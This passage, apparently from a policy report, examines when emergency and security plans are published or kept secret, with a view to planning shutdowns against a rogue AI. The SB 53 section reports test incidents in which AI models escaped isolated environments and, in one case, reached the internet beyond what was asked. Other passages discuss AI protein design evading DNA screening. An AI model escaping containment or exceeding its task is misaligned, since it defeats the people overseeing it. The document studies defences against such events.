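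Publishing the reports carried some security risk, because a hostile state could study how an unfamiliar kind of failure had spread, and some of the faults would take time to correct. But the world already knew from the blackout that such a failure was possible, so the reports revealed less than a warning about an unknown weakness would have. Power producers and grid operators in dozens of countries needed to check their own equipment, and nobody could have briefed all of them in secret. ENTSO-E also said that the recommended solutions used technology that was already available. The reports fit Swire's information-sharing case, in which disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, and here it probably helped defenders more.

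The reports also reveal less than a plan would. They describe what operators did on one day, with the equipment available that day. A plan would set out what operators intend to do next time, including the alternatives they did not need in April 2025.

### Could a takeover plan follow the same pattern?

A government could use much of this system for a plan to stop an AI takeover. It could let independent experts inspect the confidential parts. It could also build a small data centre with its own power supply and let a red team attack it, so that people could practise shutting it down and restarting it without exposing a real site.

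Reviews of AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous. There are many transmission operators, so a reader of the 2016 review could not easily guess which nine had taken part. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems, so a report on a weakness at "one developer" might identify it to anyone who follows the industry. Reviewers could publish findings about cloud companies, AI developers and power suppliers together, but they might still have to leave out some faults that they could safely describe in a review of the grid.

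The larger difficulty is that the organisations that would be involved in a shutdown aimed at a rogue AI do not work together now. Grid companies have common standards, a regulator, regional coordinators and years of shared drills, but the eighth GridEx exercise still found communication problems between bodies whose job is to coordinate. A shutdown aimed at a rogue AI would involve AI developers, cloud providers, hospitals and foreign governments as well as grid companies. RAND's exercise included only officials and analysts.

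According to DARPA, RADICS started in a laboratory with one workforce building one cranking path, and ended with three separate organisations that had to work out how to supply one another. A takeover drill could grow in the same way, starting with one data centre and its power supplier, then adding a cloud provider, a telephone company and a hospital. Each organisation could keep its own plan confidential, as in GridEx, and share only the messages the others needed.

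The participants would have to practise some unfamiliar tasks. Restoration plans rank the customers that need power first, but a takeover plan must also identify buildings that should stay disconnected while power returns around them. A list of those buildings would be sensitive because it would show an attacker where the authorities thought the AI was running. Operators could drill without the real list. The Plum Island volunteers obeyed an order to protect a building without knowing what it was for, and a power company could similarly practise keeping a fictional building disconnected.

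Help from neighbours might also be unavailable. Spain and Portugal were able to draw on working grids next door, but a takeover might lead several countries to shut down parts of their grids at once. However, a deliberate shutdown gives operators a chance to prepare. If they had agreed beforehand which parts of the grid to save, they could keep some generators running in separate islands, which would make the restart much easier than after an accident.

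The European reports are also a model for smaller AI incidents. A law could require an expert panel to investigate events such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and publish its technical findings by a deadline. The panel's leaders would come from companies that were not involved. Without such a law, each company decides how much other companies can learn from its failures.

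## The secret US procedure for shutting down mobile networks

In 2006 the US government adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), which sets out how officials can shut down mobile networks in an emergency and restore them afterwards. The government kept almost the whole procedure secret, whereas American power companies restart the grid under published rules and keep only their own plans confidential. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, spent three and a half years trying to obtain SOP 303 and ended up with a partly blacked-out copy.

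A government that wanted telephone or cloud companies to cut off a rogue AI would need a similar procedure. The companies would have to know that an order was genuine, and the public would want to know who could give one.

### Four tunnels in New York

After the bombings of London's transport system in July 2005, US authorities suspected that similar attacks might follow in New York and cut mobile service in four road tunnels. They did not tell the telephone companies or the public beforehand. This caused disorder in government and industry when people most needed to communicate, according to *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, an official summary by NSTAC, the committee that advises the president on telecommunications security.

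The committee asked for a process to ensure that companies received only consistent, authenticated orders from the government. A federal body approved SOP 303 on March 9, 2006. Under the procedure, a state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's designee or the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides whether to shut down service. The National Coordinating Center, a federal office that deals with telephone companies, asks the requester a series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary. It also authenticates the decision and notifies the companies in the affected area. A similar process restores service. A shutdown can cover a single tunnel or bridge, or an entire metropolitan area.

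NSTAC's review for 2006–2007 contained all of this, years before anyone sued. Citizens could learn from it which officials to hold responsible, without it revealing how to impersonate them.

### The San Francisco shutdown

On July 3, 2011, a police officer for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), which runs trains around San Francisco, shot and killed a homeless man named Charles Hill. The officer said Hill had attacked him with a knife. According to EPIC, a protest on July 11 disrupted several stations but injured nobody. When protesters planned another for a month later, BART cut mobile service inside four stations for three hours, which left everyone on the platforms unable to make calls, including people who had not come to protest.

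EPIC's lawyers, Rotenberg, Butler and Tran, later argued in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that SOP 303 should have governed BART's decision. The government's lawyers, Verrilli, Mizer and colleagues, replied in *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* that SOP 303 had played no part. According to DHS and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, BART had switched off a network serving its own property without coordinating with either agency. The government's account is more convincing because it explains how BART could act alone, and EPIC offered no evidence against it in its final brief.

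If so, the national procedure did nothing to restrain a local agency that controlled its own equipment. EPIC concluded instead that people had even more need to see the rules for lawful shutdowns, because otherwise they could hardly tell whether BART had broken them.

Bankston (2012) had already objected to SOP 303 itself. He argued that a shutdown would silence the lawful speech of hundreds, thousands or even millions of people, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution strictly limits the government's power to stop speech in advance. Under SOP 303, officials decide on a shutdown without a court. Bankston needed only NSTAC's public summary to argue this, so a short description of who holds a power can be enough for a serious legal objection. But he could not tell from the summary whether the questions officials had to answer were strict enough to prevent abuse.

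### A record that DHS could not find

On July 10, 2012, EPIC filed a Freedom of Information Act request with DHS for the procedure, the text of the questions, and any instructions for carrying out a shutdown. EPIC said an informed debate about shutdown powers was "impossible" without the provisions of SOP 303.

In August DHS replied that it had found no relevant records. EPIC appealed within the government, then sued in February 2013. An administrative judge's office told DHS to search again, and DHS found one relevant record, SOP 303 itself, which included the questions and instructions.

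DHS withheld almost all of the procedure. It released some headings, the title of an appendix and a sentence explaining the procedure's purpose. EPIC did not object to the removal of officials' names, telephone numbers and email addresses, so the two sides agreed from the start that some details should stay secret.

### Whether officials must say who is in danger

An agency can refuse a request only under one of the act's nine exemptions. The lawsuit depended on Exemption 7(F), which covers records that the government compiled for law enforcement if their release "could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of any individual."

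DHS argued that the procedure could stop terrorists from setting off bombs with mobile phones. If the procedure became public, an attacker might learn how officials verified one another, impersonate an official, and interfere with shutting down or restoring a network. The attacker could then keep the network running long enough to detonate a bomb, endangering the people near it.

In November 2013 the trial judge in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* ordered DHS to release the document, except for the personal details (Boasberg, 2013). He held that the government had to identify the people in danger with some specificity. "Anyone near a bomb" could mean any of the roughly 300 million people in the United States.

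Boasberg relied on an earlier case in which the government had tried to withhold photographs of American soldiers abusing detainees, arguing that publication would endanger soldiers and civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan. An appeals court had found that group too large and vague. Boasberg distinguished that case and the one before him from a case about maps of the areas that would flood if certain dams failed, because the people who live below a dam are an identifiable group.

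DHS had also relied on an exemption for techniques used in investigations or prosecutions. Boasberg rejected this because SOP 303 was meant to prevent crimes. The department replied that stopping an explosion preserved evidence, an argument he called "too little, too late."

Boasberg acknowledged that someone might misuse the document and said he was not judging whether its release was in the national interest. If the government thought release would do serious harm, it could classify the document or ask Congress for a new exemption. He suspended his order so that the government could take one of these steps or appeal.

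DHS appealed and won in February 2015. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Rogers (2015) held for a three-judge panel that "any individual" has its ordinary, broad meaning. The exemption had covered only law enforcement personnel until 1986, when Congress replaced those words with "any individual". Rogers reasoned that Congress could have written "any specifically identified individual" but did not. It is usually impossible to know in advance who will be near a bomb when it goes off.

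EPIC asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the court declined on January 11, 2016. The appeals court's decision therefore stood, and the Supreme Court did not rule on what the exemption means.

### Which side had the better argument

The government had the better argument about the law's wording. Under EPIC's interpretation, officials could withhold a document that endangered ten known people but might have to release one that endangered a million unidentified people. Verrilli and colleagues told the Supreme Court that this interpretation could require the government to make disclosures that were certain to kill people, merely because nobody could identify the victims in advance.

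EPIC's lawyers argued that if a danger to unknown people is enough to withhold a document, as the government claimed, Exemption 7(F) becomes a general exemption for public safety, which Congress never enacted. An agency could then use it to keep a document secret without following the rules for classified information. In an earlier filing, EPIC (2013) called the danger speculative because it concerned unidentified people near a hypothetical bomb at an unknown date. This argument is weaker, since every emergency plan concerns an event that has not happened.

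The worry about classification is more serious. EPIC suggested that DHS should classify SOP 303 if it was so dangerous. DHS answered that it had to share the procedure with federal police, state officials and telephone companies, and Rogers accepted this as a practical barrier. Officials had given the same reason for not classifying the substation study, although a programme for clearing company staff already existed. Clearing everyone who could receive a shutdown order in 50 states might be harder, especially if officials change jobs often.

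EPIC also made a safety argument that did not depend on the law's wording. Rotenberg, Butler and Tran, in *Reply Brief*, pointed out that a shutdown could itself cause deaths by preventing people from calling an ambulance. They cited a newspaper report that an earlier cutoff in New York had left commuters and transit workers unable to reach emergency services. The FCC had also warned that devices for jamming mobile signals could block such calls and interfere with police communications. Its warnings concerned jammers, not shutdowns by telephone companies, but either can stop someone from calling an ambulance.

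Neither court had to decide whether disclosure would prevent more deaths than it caused. Rogers held that Congress had already weighed that question when it wrote the exemptions. The case therefore settled what the government may withhold, but is poor evidence that withholding the procedure made anyone safer.

The ruling probably makes it easier to keep a federal plan for shutting down AI systems secret. Rogers repeated an earlier finding that the government can ordinarily withhold emergency plans for critical infrastructure once it shows a law enforcement purpose. A plan to stop terrorists from using an AI to attack a power station would easily meet that test, but a plan for an AI that escaped through a programming mistake might not, because an accident is not a crime. Officials could still argue that the second plan was also meant to maintain security.

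### What came out and what stayed secret

The appeals court sent the case back so that Boasberg could decide whether DHS could release any more of the document. On July 6, 2015, DHS gave him a complete copy and a redacted one. The *Notice of In Camera Filing* (2015) confirms that the redacted copy revealed some information DHS had previously withheld. Boasberg compared the two copies privately and ruled four days later that DHS did not have to release anything else.

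The public version of DHS's *NCC Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) 303* shows the procedure's purpose, its section headings, a yearly review requirement and the state offices involved. DHS blacked out other passages, saying that their release would endanger people. The dispute over whether the government could withhold the reasons for a shutdown continued after this release, and EPIC took it to the Supreme Court in August 2015.

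The released text allows limited accountability. A state legislator could find out which office in her state takes part and ask whether it had carried out the annual review, but she could not judge whether the grounds for a shutdown were too broad.

DHS had a stronger reason to withhold its methods of verifying orders than any other part of the procedure. An attacker who could send a convincing false order might cut off a city's telephones during a disaster, or restore service while police were trying to keep it off. A technical off switch for AI chips would carry the same risk that an attacker could take control of it.

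But by Kerckhoffs's rule, good verification should depend on replaceable credentials, not on keeping the whole procedure secret. DHS had reason to expect a leak anyway. Its handling rules let state and local homeland security officials pass the document to authorised security staff without asking DHS, and the telephone companies needed the instructions too. A secret shared this widely may eventually leak, as the documents on the Aurora test did.

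The questions are a harder case because citizens and attackers would both want to read them. Suppose one question is whether the threat is imminent. Publishing it would tell an attacker almost nothing and would give people grounds to object if officials cut service to prevent a peaceful protest. But if another question is whether officials have a particular kind of evidence, publishing it could show a hoaxer what to fake. Officials could publish the general standard for a shutdown and keep the specific checks secret. A judge who had read both could confirm that the checks enforced the standard.

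### Holding officials to account for a secret power

Boasberg's private reading of SOP 303 gave the public some protection, because someone outside DHS compared the blacked-out passages with the reasons for withholding them. But a judge in a records case decides only whether the law permits secrecy, and has no reason to ask whether the procedure would work or whether officials would restore service quickly enough. Rogers presumed that the coordinating centre knew service had to return promptly.

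Courts also depend heavily on the agency's own account, so the department asking for secrecy supplies most of the evidence for it. Rogers wrote that at some point "the element of trust takes over" when a knowledgeable official has sworn a sufficiently specific statement. Judges have little choice but to rely on such statements, since they are not experts on bombs or telephone networks.

A legislature can question officials about how well a procedure works and change the law if the answers are poor. It could require a secret briefing for a few members before a crisis and a public report after each shutdown. The report could give the date, the area, the duration, the official who approved it and the number of emergency calls that failed. People whose phones stopped working would already know most of this. Officials could delay the report while an investigation was under way.

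The official's name and reason matter most, because citizens cannot easily challenge a shutdown without them. Bankston's proposed safeguard, a court order, would come earlier and offer more protection, but officials may not have time to get one if a bomb is about to explode. They could instead shut the network down first and go to a judge within hours for an order to keep it off.

A shutdown aimed at a rogue AI would need similar rules. However, the mobile procedure relies on telephone companies to carry out orders voluntarily, whereas RAND's analysis of an internet shutdown supposed that the government would take control of companies. Public rules are more important in that case, because companies that can refuse orders can act as a check on officials who misuse the procedure, and companies under government control could not refuse.

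### Confidential reports about AI incidents

A state can also collect sensitive information about dangerous AI systems before any emergency. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Cal OES, 2025). It requires companies that develop the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

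Companies normally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to National Law Review, but must report sooner if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Cal OES runs a website where companies and the public can submit reports confidentially. Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of how they assess the risk of a catastrophe from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*.

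The statute exempts incident reports, internal risk assessments and reports from employees who raise concerns from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The statute also limits what the state may publish about incidents. CalMatters (2025) concluded that its transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility."

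This secrecy is stronger in one respect than the secrecy around SOP 303, because California exempted whole categories of reports and can refuse a request even when a report contains nothing dangerous. DHS had to persuade a court that releasing its procedure could endanger someone, and a judge read the document before the case ended. EPIC's method of suing to obtain the harmless parts would probably achieve much less in California.

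There are good reasons to keep reports confidential. An early report may describe a flaw the company has not yet fixed, and a company that expects its report to become public may have its lawyers make it as vague as possible. Employees may stay silent if their employer could obtain what they wrote. The review of the grid's restoration plans also relied on confidentiality.

But those reviewers also published the faults they found. SB 53's list of recipients does not include rival AI developers, cloud companies or hospitals, which may need a warning more than the governor does, so they depend on what the state decides to publish. Once the company had fixed the flaw, the state could describe the type of failure and the repair without naming the company. Readers might still guess the name, but embarrassing one company would do less harm than letting the same failure happen at others.

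Confidentiality matters only for incidents that companies have to report. According to National Law Review, the definition of a reportable incident covers unauthorised access to a model or a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A less harmful escape may not qualify. KQED describes an April 2026 test in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sealed-off computer system and sent a message, as a researcher had asked it to. It then went beyond the task and found a way to reach the wider internet. Nobody was hurt, and the model may not have deceived anyone, since a researcher had asked it to escape.

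KQED also reports that OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped an isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The public learned of the escape because OpenAI disclosed it. A planner who wants to know how often AI systems escape would also need records of harmless cases, just as airlines study near misses as well as crashes. Companies may be more willing to report these cases in confidence, since nobody could then use the reports to embarrass them. The state could then publish the number of escapes without revealing how they happened.

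The 72-hour reporting deadline in New York's RAISE Act may help officials respond while they can still contain the AI. But engineers at other companies can look for the same flaw only if the officials who receive the report are allowed to warn them and do so.

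## Biology papers that warned of attacks

California's reports on AI incidents start out confidential, and officials decide later what to publish. A scientist who finds a weakness, by contrast, normally expects to publish it, and anyone who wants the details withheld has to persuade her or the journal.

Biologists and their journals have several times had to choose whether to publish findings that could help attackers. In 2005 a leading US journal published a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply, although the health department had asked it not to. In 2012 a government advisory board dropped its request that two journals leave out the details of bird flu experiments. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft published its general findings about a weakness in the screening of DNA orders but restricted the sensitive details to vetted people, an approach called tiered access.

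### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein, a professor at Stanford University, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student there, built a mathematical model of what would happen if terrorists put a toxin into milk. They estimated that hundreds of thousands of people would fall ill in the worst cases, with the number depending on factors such as how soon someone noticed. They also recommended defences, including mandatory security rules for dairies and better heat treatment.

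Wein briefed senior government officials and dairy representatives on the work in the autumn of 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*, and when the officials did not follow up, he assumed they had no objection. The health department's spokesman gave a different account in CNN's *Feds* (2005), saying that staff had worried about the level of detail and that Wein had promised to come back to them if he submitted the paper to a journal.

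The department learned that the paper was about to appear only because reporters who had downloaded an advance copy phoned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for comment. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary of health, then wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which publishes the journal PNAS, and called the paper "a road map for terrorists". PNAS postponed the paper for about a month while the two sides talked, then published it on June 28, 2005, without substantive changes. The department could not stop publication because the information was not classified.

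By then the general idea was already public, because the New York Times had printed an article by Wein on May 30 that outlined a possible attack. The government could only hope to keep the details secret.

### The case for and against printing it

Simonson objected to the paper's account of weak points in the supply chain and its figures for how much toxin an attacker would need. A spokesman added that the health department would have to deal with the consequences if the academy turned out to be wrong. That is a fair complaint about who bears the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk was large.

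Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association argued in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* that publication is risky even if terrorists already know the information, as its defenders usually say, because criminals and disturbed people copy what they see in the news. He also feared that frightened customers would stop buying milk. He favoured a proposal by Brian Gorman for journals and security officials to examine a worrying paper together, and for its author to get a hearing if the two sides could not agree.

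Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended the decision in an editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005). He said that a terrorist could find everything useful in the paper through a simple web search. He also gave two reasons for publishing, which Reason's *Bioterrorism* quotes. The first was that better defences often come from people nobody would have thought to ask, so a call for faster tests for the toxin should reach as many scientists as possible. The second was that if only government contractors made such calculations, in secret, the government might badly overestimate or underestimate the danger. Wein added, in *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005), that publication helps the public put pressure on slow officials.

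The web search argument is the weakest of these. Like the substation study, Wein and Liu's paper combined scattered facts into a result that was not on the web. But the result probably helped attackers less here, because a group that could not obtain the toxin had no use for the rest of the model. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, argued that getting the toxin was the real obstacle and that Wein and Liu had greatly underestimated it.

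Leitenberg was more worried about exaggeration. He wrote that American alarm about bioterrorism between 1996 and 1998 had provoked al-Qaeda's interest in it. If he is right, the newspaper article may have done more harm than the journal's equations, and the government's protest added to that harm. Detlefsen counted more than 500 newspapers that ran the story. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression can add to harm in this way.

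PNAS had no tested method for making the decision. Several journals had agreed in 2003 to review papers for security risks, and PNAS had done so here. Campbell reports in *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals* that before this paper, PNAS had handled more than 100 papers involving the most dangerous agents without delaying or changing any on security grounds, and the American Society for Microbiology had reviewed more than 500 without withholding any. These figures may mean that very few papers are dangerous, or that editors seldom recognise the ones that are. Nature asked its reviewers only an open question, whether publication might be undesirable for security reasons. Elisa Harris, a security analyst, told Check that editors and scientists needed real guidelines.

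### How secrecy spoiled the estimate

Much of the dispute about the model concerned one number, the share of the toxin that ordinary pasteurisation destroys. Detlefsen says that Wein and Liu took their figure from experiments on other foods. Government scientists had tested milk in the 1950s, and others had tested it more recently. Both groups found that pasteurisation worked much better than the model assumed, but neither study was public, so Wein could not have used either.

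In talks during the month's delay, officials told the academy that dairies had improved their pasteurisation since 2001, and Alberts acknowledged that the country might therefore be safer than the paper suggested, Fox News reported. Wein made the same concession to Stanford GSB (2005). Leitenberg complained that the editors had nevertheless printed the original projections. His complaint had merit, because anyone who read only the paper would have been left with a number that Wein himself now thought too high.

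FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2005) reported that some scientists who had read the paper wanted it rebutted rather than censored. Something like a rebuttal came only in 2010, when *The Case of Botulinum Toxin in Milk*, by Weingart, Schreiber and colleagues, reported experiments in which standard pasteurisation protected milk far better than people had expected. Not all research on this agrees, but the team did the experiments because of a public scenario and knew of no earlier published measurements.

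So Alberts was right that secret analysis can mislead, but the defenders' own secrecy caused the damage. A finding that an attack would probably fail is usually safe to release and may discourage attempts. Planners who keep everything about a takeover in one confidential file could make the same mistake by withholding, for example, the results of a drill showing that hospitals can last longer without power than anyone had assumed.

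### What the dairies changed, and when

Dairies did improve their security, but much of the evidence suggests they made changes before the paper came out. The FDA had raised this threat with the industry in 2002. In 2004 a government transport research centre wrote a restricted report for dairies on their weaknesses and how to deal with them. David Acheson of the FDA wrote in the National Academies volume that individual producers and the industry as a whole then made changes. Dairy Foods' *Committed to Security* (2005) includes a joint statement in which three dairy organisations list tamper-evident seals, staff screening and extra pasteurisation safeguards.

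A restricted warning therefore seems to have worked better for the dairies than for the electricity companies after the Aurora test. The two cases are hard to compare, though, because FERC audited the utilities, while the dairies were describing their own efforts. Many of the guidelines for dairies were voluntary, and the FDA had no authority to regulate the security of the food supply. Publicity is one of the few ways an agency without such authority can get companies to act faster, and Alberts thought that alerting the public and the states would help the government reach full compliance.

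It is hard to establish whether the 2005 paper led to better protection of the milk supply. Some processors later increased their heat treatment well above the legal minimum, and food scientists have linked this to the paper, but the industry had begun such changes earlier. Food Safety Magazine reports that a system to trace milk shipments received federal money in late 2005, but the timing alone does not show that the paper prompted the funding.

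The extra heating may also have been harmful. Food scientists found that listeria, a bacterium that sometimes gets into milk after pasteurisation, grew better in milk that had been heated more. They estimated that if every US dairy adopted the hotter process, yearly deaths from listeria in milk would rise from 18 to 670. Wein had said his remedies would cost about a cent per half-gallon. Acheson calculated that if all of the roughly one million deliveries a year were tested, a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly condemn 10,000 of them. A frightening scenario can lead people to adopt a fix that kills more people than the attack would, and decisions about whether to publish such scenarios have to take that risk into account.

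The FDA also taught food companies its method for assessing their weaknesses, so that they could assess themselves. Its own more detailed assessments were classified, and it could not readily share them with the companies. A government preparing for an AI takeover could do the same with hospitals, water companies and food distributors. Each would learn what it could not operate without, and nobody would have to circulate a national list of these dependencies.

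### Two bird flu papers and a reversal

The US government had already set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to handle disputes like this one. Its first meeting was due two days after the milk paper appeared. Alberts suggested that the board use the paper as a case study, but the board's hardest case came in 2011.

Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Fouchier had submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature.

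In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the papers without key details. It thought the methods sections posed too great a danger to public health, MDedge reported. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* attributes the advice to fears of bioterrorism and of an accidental release of the viruses. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back.

On March 30, 2012, after meeting for two days to consider revised versions of the papers, the board changed its mind. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously that Kawaoka's paper should be published in full, and 12 to 6 that Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions should be published after further scientific review and revision.

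NIH listed what had influenced the board: clearer manuscripts, the views of more influenza specialists, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information. The board had concluded that the findings could be applied directly to work already under way. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he believed that members now understood how close circulating viruses might be to spreading between mammals. If they were that close, people monitoring wild viruses would need to know which changes to look for, and withholding the details would have kept that from them.

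This is a good reason for publication, but outsiders could not fully check it because part of the evidence was unpublished and part concerned security. The reversal is also a poor test of the original advice, because both the papers and the evidence had changed. Six members still voted against Fouchier's paper, and the board's chairman, Paul Keim, was disappointed with the outcome, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

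### Why a restricted version was hard to share

The board's first plan was a form of tiered access in which the public would read shortened papers and selected scientists would get the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The journals agreed in principle, on condition that the US government develop a mechanism to make it work.

Such a mechanism would have had to operate in many countries, because influenza spreads across borders and the scientists who track it work around the world. An American office would have had to decide which foreign laboratories to trust. A country whose scientists were excluded might well have become less willing to share its own data on the virus.

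The US and Dutch governments also had a say in publication. In April 2012 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, agreed that both papers should be published in full. HealthDay (2012) reported that Nature was ready to publish Kawaoka's, but Science was still waiting for Dutch regulators to decide about Fouchier's. An arrangement for sharing Fouchier's paper secretly would hardly have been simpler than publishing it openly, since one government's approval was not enough even for that.

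The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 1% chance of leaking the details in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with ten laboratories and about 63% with 100. The board could have kept the list short only by leaving out people who needed the information, and a long list would probably not have stayed secret.

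### The DNA screening study

Some companies make DNA to order. Before agreeing to make a sequence, they use software to compare it with those of known dangerous proteins. The 2025 study found that AI programs for designing proteins could weaken this check by rewriting a dangerous protein's sequence so that it no longer looked like the original.

The project began in October 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI safety. With Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, he used AI to produce altered versions of one toxin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed the companies' screening, according to The Tech (2025). At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then responsible for biosecurity at the White House's National Security Council, told the researchers they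 probably did not want to distribute the paper.

They took the advice and went to the companies, as Gregory Lewis recommends. This resembles coordinated disclosure in software, in which a researcher tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz outlines the larger study that followed. The team used open-source design programs to create variants of many proteins of concern, then tested whether the companies' screening tools would recognise them. The tools were unreliable and missed thousands of variants, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The researchers and the companies then wrote and installed improvements and repeated the test. The updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reported.

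The improvement was plainly large, but the 97% is not directly comparable with the "virtually all" that got through in 2023. The first test used variants of a single toxin, and the 97% covers only the sequences that the team considered most likely to work like the original protein.

Science published the results on October 2, 2025, almost two years after the first technical report. The delay gave the companies time to repair their software, but somebody else could have discovered the weakness while the team kept it secret, because the design programs were open to anyone.

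The published paper reports that the weakness existed, how the team tested for it and how well the repair worked. The researchers gave the more sensitive data to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, which controls access to it. Companies can therefore learn from the paper that they need to update their software, and specialists who want to check or extend the results can apply to IBBIS for the data. The arrangement depends on IBBIS judging applicants well, because the data will spread if it is too lenient, and if it is too strict it will turn away the unexpected contributors Alberts was counting on, such as a student with a good idea and no reputation.

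### What the repair left open

The updated tools still missed 3% of the most dangerous sequences. Nobody knows how many of those would do harm, because the team took the sensible precaution of using computer predictions instead of making the proteins. The study therefore measured how well the software recognises suspicious designs, not how much danger it prevents.

A harder problem is that screening looks for relatives of proteins already known to be dangerous, and better matching against a list cannot fully solve this. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the significant challenge for the future would be predicting harmful proteins that people had yet to create.

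The repair will also go out of date. Integrated DNA Technologies, one of the participating companies, concluded that the industry must keep testing its tools against new designs. Each round of tests will produce more sensitive data that someone must protect. An update also works only at companies that install it, so attackers can still order from a supplier that does not screen its orders.

These criticisms are more about the limits of screening than about the decision to restrict the data. Publishing the paper would have been much harder to defend if nobody had fixed the tools, or if most suppliers had ignored the problem.

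### Could people share a takeover plan this way?

Tiered access worked in 2025 largely because the danger could be stopped at DNA synthesis. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper on how the team organised the work, calls synthesis a key choke point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical object. A few companies control this step, and they already had screening software that they could update. They and the researchers were also willing to trust an organisation outside government with the data.

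The table compares the three biology cases with three parts of a plan against an AI takeover. The entries for the plan are judgements about how the biology cases apply to it.

| Information | Who has to act on it | What they can do | Who could keep the sensitive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk model, 2005 | Dairies, officials and outside scientists | Improve heating and security, partly done already | No obvious body outside government |
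| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Influenza specialists in many countries | Watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses | A US mechanism that the journals were waiting for |
| DNA screening study, 2025 | DNA companies and makers of screening tools | Update their software | IBBIS |
| A fault in equipment that disconnects data centres | Its makers and the operators who use it | Often a change of software or settings | An industry body or a regulator |
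| A ranking of the most critical grid equipment | Equipment owners and the government | Buy spares and build alternative routes, over years | The government, perhaps for decades |
| How to get through a long shutdown | Almost everyone | Store supplies and practise | Nobody, because most of it can be public |

Some parts of a plan to stop an AI takeover would rely on defenders who are easy to identify, such as the power companies that supply large data centres. Many of these companies already exchange confidential information about restarting the grid. But the wider the plan, the more it resembles the bird flu case, because it then depends on governments that distrust one another.

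The lack of a quick fix is a bigger obstacle. The DNA companies have updated their software, so a leak from IBBIS would now do much less harm than one in 2023. A list of critical substations would stay sensitive for years, and its keepers would have to protect it just as closely through changes of staff and government, which DHS failed to do with its Aurora documents.

Finding a custodian may be the most difficult part. An AI developer would be a poor choice to hold evidence about failures of its own systems. A government could hold infrastructure details, but EPIC's lawsuit over the mobile network procedure shows how little citizens can then find out. An international body like IBBIS would attract less suspicion, but the United States and China probably wouldn't give it instructions for switching off their own power stations. Each country would more likely keep its own switching plans and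 share only what a joint response needs, such as whom to call and how to confirm that an order is genuine.

Faults in disconnection equipment are much more like the DNA case. A few suppliers may serve most of the large data centres, and they could fix a fault and send the update to every customer before anyone described the fault publicly. The details would then need to stay secret for months instead of decades.

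## Software flaws and AI systems that find them

Software companies and the researchers who find flaws in their products have argued for decades about how long a flaw should stay secret. Most of them now accept coordinated disclosure, usually with a deadline after which the finder tells the public. Researchers have measured what happens to secret and published flaws, so the evidence is much better than for power grids or biology. But most of that evidence comes from when finding flaws took skilled people, and AI systems can now find them too.

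### From private reports to deadlines

Researchers who found a software flaw used to have little choice but to report it privately to the company and wait. Some companies took so long that researchers set up public "full-disclosure" mailing lists in the 1990s (Ozment 2005). Publishing a flaw there warned users and embarrassed the company, but it also told attackers about a weakness that nobody had fixed. In 2007, the prominent security writer Bruce Schneier was still defending full disclosure, arguing that public scrutiny was the only reliable way to improve security.

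The two sides began to compromise around 2000. Under the RFPolicy, a set of guidelines described in CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?*, researchers were to contact the company privately and give it time to produce a fix. If that time ran out, they could publish. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000), a US centre that collects reports of flaws and issues warnings, announced that it would publish each flaw 45 days after the first report, even if no patch existed. It allowed exceptions, for example when attackers were already using the flaw.

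Companies could therefore no longer keep a flaw secret indefinitely, and supporters of full disclosure agreed to wait. CERT/CC still refused to publish code for exploiting flaws, according to ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000). The centre later explained that without responsible publication, people who found flaws often felt they had to go public to "coerce" companies into acting.

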